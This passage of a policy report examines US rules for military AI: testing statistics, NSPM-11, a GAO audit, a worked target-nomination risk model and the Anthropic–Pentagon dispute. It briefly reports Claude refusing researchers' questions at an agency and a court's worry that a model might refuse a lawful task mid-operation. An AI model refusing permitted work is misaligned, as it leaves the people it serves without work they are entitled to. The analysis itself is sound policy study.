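Both the technology and military doctrine are making the distinction harder to defend. Just Security's article points out that in the war with Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after anyone aimed a weapon. It also notes that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps don't fit clearly into the directive's categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software from detection to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

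The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, reports that the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

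That assurance does not address the concern about decision support, where a person makes the decision but may rely on a wrong recommendation. A House subcommittee has proposed controls on such software, including systems for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

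### The responsible AI tenets

Software outside the directive still comes under the Pentagon's general guidance on responsible AI. In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, sent a memo with six tenets for putting the ethical principles into practice. The tenets mainly stress department-wide oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article. The memo also created a working council and required it to write a plan for implementing the tenets, MeriTalk reported. The resulting 2022 strategy and pathway contains 64 planned actions.

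Alissa Czyz, who directed the 2026 audit of this work, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 does require AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 pathway. No equivalent directive covers decision-support systems, so a project team that neglects the tenets when building one may face few consequences.

### Rules for intelligence and homeland security agencies

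The current policy for these agencies is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions". This is close to the opposite of brittleness and goes further than the directive's test against design requirements. Agencies must also test and validate their systems. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard testing methods, and it calls for a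 national security AI test range if Congress funds it.

The text on bias is narrower. It bars agencies from developing or using AI that embeds "ideological bias" and requires respect for civil liberties and the Constitution. It doesn't require agencies to compare error rates between groups, so an agency could comply with the clause on ideological bias without checking whether its face recognition produces more false matches for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans.

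More detailed rules were due within 90 days in a separate governance policy for national security systems. Under the memorandum, that policy should follow the government's civilian AI guidance as closely as appropriate. The civilian guidance requires high-impact systems to be tested before use and monitored afterwards. At the Department of Homeland Security, the rules can therefore depend on whether a system counts as a national security system. For example, the civilian guidance may cover a passport gate but not an intelligence tool.

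Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about its overall effect. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), considers its promises on civil liberties lip service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* finds several restraints in it, including protection against models with undetected flaws. The text supports both readings. It requires rigorous testing but also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it holds the chain of command accountable for how agencies use AI, instead of outside regulators. Commanders are therefore responsible for errors they may have no independent way to find.

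### What testing must add for learned systems

Weapons testers traditionally check a finished design and then assume that every copy behaves the same way. According to the baseline in the National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force, learned systems also need tests across many conditions, retesting after updates, and monitoring during use.

Five types of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 60 combinations of test conditions. Showing that the error rate in one combination is probably below 1 per cent takes 300 trials without a failure, so testing all 60 would take about 18,000 trials. Few programmes could afford that with real vehicles, so testers have to choose. The radar experiments suggest concentrating on the conditions in which the system will operate, especially those furthest from the training data.

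After a model is retrained, testers must compare its individual errors with the old version's, as well as the total scores. Suppose a detector gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right. The contractor retrains it, and it again gets 900 right, but it has corrected 50 old errors and made 50 new ones. If all the new errors are among the test set's 100 pictures taken in fog, accuracy in fog could have dropped from 90 to 40 per cent.

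Directive 3000.09 requires tests after a change to a system to check that its "critical safety features" have not been degraded. A general loss of accuracy in fog might not count as degrading a safety feature. The directive also requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system on new data, which would help a force retrain its detectors for a new theatre, as the US military did for Ukraine. Every retrained copy then needs testing, so rapid retraining is useful only if testing is fast enough to match.

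NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would remove one obstacle to retesting, because an agency that tests a chatbot in March otherwise cannot be sure that its staff are using the same model in April.

Monitoring means checking a sample of the system's answers against independent evidence. If accuracy drops from 90 to 70 per cent, checking 50 detections will usually reveal it, because about 35 will be correct instead of 45. A drop to 85 per cent takes about 250 checks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Monitors must also examine some imagery in which the system found nothing, to count the targets it missed. After an air strike, independent evidence may be unavailable, so an agency may have to run these checks on places it can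 visit or photograph again.

### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, prioritizes speed. Lawfare says its central aim is to turn the US military into an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy provides for waiving requirements not set by statute and for fielding new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 and the responsible AI tenets are department policy, so in principle officials could waive parts of them without asking Congress.

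Thirty days is enough for some tests. The nuclear benchmark that Jensen and colleagues built has 9,514 prompts, and a computer can run all of them on a new model five times in well under a month. An agency that keeps such a test set ready could quickly check whether the new version behaves differently from the last. This matters because Claude Opus 5.5 marked targets on Vals AI's satellite images far more often than a version released a year earlier. But a month is very short for recruiting analysts, training them on the new model and measuring whether they catch its errors.

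Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Some delays are also hard to justify. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the services should not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the press release, adds that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

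Reusing old reviews saves time and is reasonable for a mechanical part. It is riskier for a learned system, which can fail when its surroundings change, even if its software and purpose stay the same. A detector that separates drones from birds on one coast may fail on another coast where the birds are different.

The office best placed to catch such problems, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. It oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions, independently of the people who develop and buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, saying parts of its work were redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against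 adaptive enemies.

The military services and contractors run most tests themselves, so the cuts do not end testing of these systems. But under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests and for data collection after fielding, and directs how much testing a changed system needs. With fewer staff, it has to examine fewer systems or examine each one less closely.

Suppliers also have less control over how the military uses their models. The Pentagon now requires vendors to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association. In February and March 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary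 exceptions. A supplier that thinks its model is too unreliable for a task may therefore be unable to forbid that use, so more depends on the government's own testing.

### The audit of October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of this work on 14 October 2026 as *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

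Most of the ten projects reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets. The table gives three of the less reassuring answers. Its last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all Pentagon projects to which each answer applies, calculated as if GAO had picked the ten at random.

| Answer | Officials out of 10 | Compatible share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
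| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding | 3 | 7–65% |

The ranges are too wide to show how common any of these problems is, and they may still understate the uncertainty because GAO did not select the projects at random. The survey does show that the problems exist. At least three projects had reached the point of an official audit while the responsible official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in use.

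Identifying a risk is part of good practice, and the four officials who did not report one may have had safer systems or may not have looked for risks. Some projects were at an early stage, according to Czyz, so their teams may not yet have had a monitoring plan to know about. News reports also differ on the second answer. NPR wrote that the requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, whereas EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) wrote that no requirements matched them, which would be a more serious gap.

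GAO's evidence on the Pentagon's organisation is firmer because it comes from a count rather than a sample. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the 2022 pathway were incomplete in April 2026, and that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The three staff members would each have 126 of the 378 projects to support.

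The Department of Defense's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that closer collaboration could have eased. For example, offices interpreted the same guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The council still had no charter setting out its duties and how often it should meet, although the department's 2022 pathway required it to adopt one.

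GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Older recommendations are a better sign of how quickly the Pentagon acts. GAO had earlier asked it to improve planning for its AI workforce, and in September 2025 the Pentagon had still not fully carried out some of that advice. GAO has now suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on its AI workforce and on who is responsible for what.

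These findings concern procedures, and GAO did not publish accuracy or error rates for the ten systems. A detector may be excellent despite poor paperwork, or may rely on image backgrounds even though the project followed every tenet. But without defined requirements and monitoring, the department would struggle to tell whether a detector is reliable.

### Legal review and rules outside the United States

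Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare," whether it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires similar reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a full one before fielding.

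A lawyer can judge a conventional shell largely from its design and effects. For a learned system, the lawyer also needs to know how often it confuses civilians with fighters, and in which conditions. Desert tests would provide little evidence of whether the weapon can tell them apart in a city. The directive also requires legal review of modifications, so a system that engineers retrain every 90 days could need four reviews a year. Article 36 is worded broadly enough for a government to include targeting software that is not itself a weapon, but governments decide for themselves how to apply it and need not publish the results.

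The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and the examination of data for bias in high-risk systems, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on how a system is used, the Act can apply to a face recognition program that a border force uses for ordinary migration control, but not to the same program when an army uses it only to identify enemy fighters. European forces therefore depend on national rules for most of the systems discussed here.

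Negotiators at the United Nations have focused on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them since 2016 under a treaty on conventional weapons, and the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement. According to Just Security's article, progress has been slow partly because of disagreement over what counts as such a weapon. Since 2024, the General Assembly has also considered military uses of AI beyond weapons, but its resolutions do not bind states. Like Directive 3000.09, an agreement limited to autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends a target to a human planner.

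## How to weigh the risks before adoption

Existing rules rarely state how many errors a system may make, so an agency has to decide that for each use. It can do this in six steps: define the task and conditions of use, compare the system with whatever it would replace, measure the system's errors, estimate how many of them reviewers will catch, weigh the harm the remaining errors would do, and set limits on use and triggers for withdrawal.

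### The six steps in an invented case

A headquarters considering software that nominates targets for air strikes can't test it on a task as vague as "find enemy targets." It could test whether the software finds rocket launchers in daytime drone video of open country, with an intelligence team checking every nomination before a commander sees it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 brief for commanders, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions of what people will do, for which accurate models don't exist. Software might be good at estimating how far a launcher can fire but bad at predicting whether its crew will fire tonight, so the headquarters needs separate evidence for each.

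The headquarters then compares the software with the analysts who do the work now. Suppose 2 per cent of the software's nominations are wrong, against 5 per cent of the analysts', but the software nominates 1,000 targets in the time the analysts need for 200. In that time, the software makes 20 mistakes and the analysts make 10. If the commander would eventually strike 1,000 targets either way, using the software cuts the number of wrong nominations from 50 to 20. If 800 of those strikes would happen only because the software is fast, using it raises the number from 10 to 20.

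An average error rate of 2 per cent could combine a rate of 1 per cent in open ground, where the system makes four-fifths of its target nominations, with 6 per cent near villages. Testers therefore need to report errors by terrain, weather and vehicle type and, for systems that identify people, by group.

The headquarters can estimate how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting known errors among the nominations in an exercise. If the reviewers reject 32 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 80 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could be between about 65 and 90 per cent. The planted errors must resemble the software's real ones, and the reviewers must work at wartime speed.

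The number of wrong targets that get through is

remaining errors = nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a system produces 1,000 outputs in the tested conditions with an error rate of 2 per cent, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, they miss 4 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2). If the war moves to new terrain, which raises the error rate to 10 per cent, and haste lowers the catch rate to 50 per cent, they miss 50 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5).

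| Conditions | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Haste only | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| New terrain only | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| New terrain and haste | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The software makes five times as many errors and reviewers miss 2.5 times as large a share of them, so 12.5 times as many errors get past review. These changes are likely to occur together, because the first days of a war bring unfamiliar conditions and pressure to act.

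The headquarters next has to weigh the harm. If one wrong target in ten is a building with 20 civilians inside, 4 mistakes would kill 8 civilians on average and 50 would kill 100. It must also count the launchers that the software misses, since they can go on firing. Deliberate attacks on civilians cannot be weighed this way, because the law forbids them whatever the military gain. Obeying the law may not be enough. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, points out that self-driving cars crashed while strictly following the rules of the road because they did not anticipate bad human driving. It argues that militaries should likewise aim to avoid accidental casualties as well as comply with the law.

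Finally, the headquarters sets limits. If it will accept at most 10 wrong targets per 1,000, it can tolerate an error rate of 5 per cent before review when reviewers catch 80 per cent of mistakes, but only 2 per cent when they catch half. The figure of 10 is a moral and political choice that arithmetic can't justify.

A withdrawal trigger also needs a number. Staff could check a random 100 nominations against independent evidence and suspend the software if 6 or more are wrong. At an error rate of 2 per cent, about 1.5 per cent of checks would lead to suspension by chance alone, compared with about 94 per cent of checks at an error rate of 10 per cent.

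Checks must be frequent enough to match the pace of strikes. According to Opinio Juris, the United States credits its systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, a problem that began just after a weekly check could affect 7,000 nominations before the next one. In the worst conditions in the table, 350 wrong targets could get through in that time. Suspending a system also requires people who can take over its work, so a force that has cut its targeting staff because of the software cannot easily switch it off during a campaign.

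### Why one model's errors repeat

Two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose analysts in 100 units each have to classify a walled school, and each analyst has an independent 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a military site. On average two units will be wrong, and the chance that more than ten will be wrong is below one in 10,000. Now suppose all 100 units use the same model, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it has learned to treat walled compounds as military. Most likely no unit will be wrong, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all of them will be.

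Copies of a model share errors because they have the same parameters and so respond to the same picture in the same way. A language model's output includes some randomness, but every copy has the same tendencies. Analysts differ in training, experience and attention, so their mistakes vary more. But their mistakes are not fully independent. The reviewers at Minab, for example, relied on the same outdated record.

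When all copies of a model share the same errors, engineers can correct them with a single update. But a second copy is a poor check on the first because it shares those errors. A useful check needs different evidence, such as a newer photograph or a report from someone near the site.

### How many tests are enough

Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

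p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a failure rate below 1 per cent therefore takes 300 trials without a failure. Confirming one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or about 47,000 if there is a single failure.

The trials must be independent and take place in the relevant conditions. A drone can record 30,000 frames of one lorry in under 20 minutes, but the frames are nearly identical, so together they count as little more than one trial. Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the battlefield.

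Other safety-critical fields have scales for acceptable failure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes one with four "safety integrity levels". The paper is by Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. A safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, while one at the highest may fail at most 0.01 per cent of the time. Confirming the highest level by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A review team that catches 80 per cent of errors fails 20 per cent of the time, which is too often even for the lowest level.

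### Assurance cases and readiness levels

Few agencies can run 30,000 realistic trials, so most have to combine tests with other evidence. One way to do this is an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for the Pentagon. The main claim is that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

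For the target software, one smaller claim might be that at most 2 per cent of nominations in open country are wrong, with field tests as evidence. Another might be that reviewers catch at least 80 per cent of errors, with the exercise using planted mistakes as evidence. A critic can then raise a specific doubt, which safety engineers call a defeater, such as that the software may be recognising the test range instead of the launchers. The developers would have to answer with a test that hides the launchers or changes the background.

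A single argument can also reveal gaps between separate reviews. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot reviewed by two groups. A security team looks for familiar software flaws but not for altered images that fool the model, while a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot even though a printed patch would send it off course. Under their framework, approval also depends on the agency reassessing the fielded system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

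The framework doesn't say how much risk is acceptable and leaves developers to agree on the criteria with those affected. Khlaaf and Myers West object to giving technologists this influence. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and believed that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept. Secrecy would make it difficult to debate each weapon publicly, but a legislature could still set limits for broad classes of use.

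Readiness levels are a simpler tool. The Pentagon has long rated technology from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They propose five additional gates: alignment with commanders' intentions and the law, confidence justified by tests, governance, suitable data, and trained people. A system must pass all five, so high accuracy can't compensate for untrained operators. Governance includes a way to shut the system down and a contract that lets the military inspect and update the model.

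Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding whether a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. A single label such as "ready" can mislead, so a system's certificate should state the conditions under which it is valid.

### Three uses with different stakes

Maintenance forecasting is the easiest of the three uses to approve. Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicle engines, of which 50 will fail next month, and software flags 100 engines, including 40 of those 50. Mechanics who inspected only the flagged engines would check 60 healthy ones and miss 10 that will fail. If the army keeps its usual inspections and uses the software only to add more, an error mainly wastes work. Mechanics also learn within weeks whether a forecast was right, so they can notice if dust or a new fuel makes the software less accurate. The risk rises, particularly for aircraft, if the army starts skipping inspections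 because the software predicts no fault, so that change would need its own approval.

Border identification needs more care. Suppose the software at automatic passport gates wrongly rejects 1 per cent of travellers in one group and 3 per cent in another. If 10,000 people from each group use the gates every day, 100 from the first and 300 from the second will wrongly be sent to an officer. The harm is a short delay if the officer examines each person afresh, but much greater if the officer treats the rejection as evidence of fraud.

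The gate can also wrongly accept an impostor, and nobody is likely to notice. The agency would need to test for this by sending volunteers through with other people's passports and reporting the results by group. Passports record nationality, sex and age, so the agency can monitor rejections by group without collecting new information. It could suspend the gates if the rate in any group doubles. Approval for this task should not extend to searching crowds for people on a watchlist, where even accurate software can produce mostly false matches and a mistake can lead to an arrest.

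Target nomination has the highest stakes because errors can kill, evidence about them arrives late, and the enemy is trying to cause them. The headquarters could limit nominations to the number its reviewers can check properly. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, ten reviewers working 12 hours a day can complete 480, so the limit should be 480 a day even if the software can produce 1,000. The headquarters could also require new imagery before any strike on a building. Until it has measured what share of errors reviewers catch, the cautious assumption is that they catch none, which leaves 20 wrong targets per 1,000 in the tested conditions and 100 per 1,000 in the new terrain.

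The same software carries far less risk if the headquarters uses its output only to decide where to send a drone for a closer look. A false detection then wastes some flying time. The headquarters would also have a record of which nominations were right before it considered using them to plan strikes.

### The case for faster adoption

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also leads to deaths, because people already make deadly mistakes. In 2015, for example, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, expects autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce casualties from misidentified targets. Hot Air's *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel* (2021) quotes Work as calling it a moral imperative "to at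 least pursue this hypothesis".

Heller (2023) supports the argument in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. Heller says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is free of negative emotions. Psychological research shows that no one meets this ideal, especially in combat. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers do.

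Khlaaf and Myers West argue that average human performance is the wrong standard for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. They would instead apply the same kind of risk limits used for other safety-critical technology. Their argument is a good reason not to approve a system merely because it outperforms a tired analyst. But an agency that rejects the system will still rely on the analyst, so it needs to compare the two to know which choice does less harm.

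The invented headquarters can calculate the risk of adopting the software early. If reviewers also catch 80 per cent of the analysts' errors, the present method leaves 10 wrong targets per 1,000. The software leaves 4 if conditions match the tests and 50 if they change and reviewers hurry. If the analysts would do equally well in both cases, the software causes more mistakes on average when the chance of the bad conditions is above about 13 per cent. Below that, each 1,000 strikes planned without it would cause extra deaths. Work's hypothesis may well be true for some tasks, but an agency can learn which ones only by testing.

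AI might also help protect civilians directly. In Opinio Juris, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey report the Pentagon's claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. They point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. They add that if a tool makes extra precautions feasible, the law may require a military to take them.

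### Adoption with strong testing

CSET's researchers want militaries to benefit from decision support but use it only in conditions they understand. Their brief recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. It also recommends that operators train on the system's limitations, that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam, and that units renew their certification regularly. Each unit would have an officer who records the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

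This position fits the six steps well because it makes approval temporary and local. It also lets forces learn about a system by using it, since they would otherwise discover few of its faults. But it depends on commanders keeping to the limits when a war goes badly, and CSET itself warns that organisations may rely too heavily on such tools in extreme situations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most valuable when decisions must be fast or communications have failed. In those same conditions, a model's fragility is most dangerous, operators are most inclined to trust the model, and nobody may be able to intervene. Strict limits could therefore rule out the uses for which a military bought the system. The limits may still be justified, but a buyer should subtract the value of those uses from the expected benefits.

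### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over "any lawful use" of the company's models turned these questions into a legal battle. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. But he argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, were not yet reliable enough to power them. He also said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making them more reliable.

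Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the right level of autonomy depends on the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. An American defence system might have 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to identify it. A laser might protect sleeping soldiers by shooting down drones on its own. In both cases the weapon attacks an approaching object, and few civilians are likely to be nearby.

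The six steps support part of Michael's argument, because a human operator who cannot react in time would catch few errors. Failing to fire could also be the worst mistake. But his examples don't show that a frontier language model is the right tool. A narrower system that tracks objects by radar might do the job better, and its reliability would be a separate question from Claude's.

Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but he rejected them because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his version. The disagreement is also about who decides how the AI is used. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions in its contracts, while the Pentagon wanted to judge each use itself. Pentagon officials said uncrewed weapons would always remain under human oversight, according to The Nation (2026). Human Rights Watch doubts this in *US Military's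 Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) because it thinks the January AI strategy removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred its products from defence contracts. A judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

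In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the court did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic warned that a model might attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon warned that one might refuse a lawful task. A buyer has to measure how often both failures occur, because training that makes one rarer may make the other more common.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued from earlier cases that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

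### Whether decision support is any safer

Khlaaf thinks Anthropic drew its line in the wrong place. She argues that if its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are too unreliable for decision support as well. The main difference is a human reviewer, who may accept whatever the machine recommends. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she cited a case in which a language model that Israel used to translate intercepted messages confused an Arabic word for "payment" with one for "payload", and people were added to a target list as a result. Someone caught that mistake, but she doubts that reviewers under pressure always will.

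She also points out that militaries link several systems, so errors can accumulate. If five steps are each 95 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77 per cent of the time.

How far Khlaaf's conclusion holds depends on the share of errors that human reviewers catch. If they catch none, decision support and an autonomous weapon produce the same 20 wrong strikes. If they catch 80 per cent, decision support produces only 4. Her example supports both views, because the model made a dangerous mistake and a person stopped it. Her estimate that such systems are 30 to 60 per cent accurate can't apply to every task, since translating a message and finding a tank are very different. Her argument is strongest against agencies that cite human review as a safeguard without having measured how many errors it catches.

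Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, shares part of her concern. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* summarises his view that the real risks come less from killer drones than from generals who trust their dashboards too much.

### Bans and binding rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaign groups support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. They argue that algorithms detect patterns but do not understand context, such as an attempt to surrender. A ban also has an advantage over case-by-case approval, because a commander under pressure cannot relax it by adjusting an estimate.

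Robert Work argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019). He said that campaigners would sacrifice soldiers and civilians to prevent a weapon that did not exist, and that a broad ban could also stop software that helps people aim more accurately. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, replied that it wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control. Such a treaty would not have to forbid software that helps people make decisions. Work's claim that the weapon did not exist is also weaker now that Ukraine has drones that search for targets themselves.

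The computer scientist Stuart Russell worried less about individual errors than about cheap swarms of small drones that terrorists or brutal governments could use for mass killing. He thought Work should propose treaty language that would permit the beneficial uses and prevent such swarms. Better target recognition would not address this concern and could make the swarms more dangerous.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight of any system that both relies on machine learning with risks such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings and helps select targets or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The rules would also cover planning software such as the invented headquarters uses, but not the maintenance forecaster or the passport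 gate.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that governments may resist such rules for fear of falling behind rivals. That is a stronger argument against a ban than against mandatory testing, because a force that knows where its systems fail has an advantage over one that doesn't. Shoker and Dorsey would go further and require states to prove, before deployment, that a system can operate within the law. In practice, the headquarters would have to produce its error and catch rates before the first strike, and could not use the software in any terrain where it had no figures.
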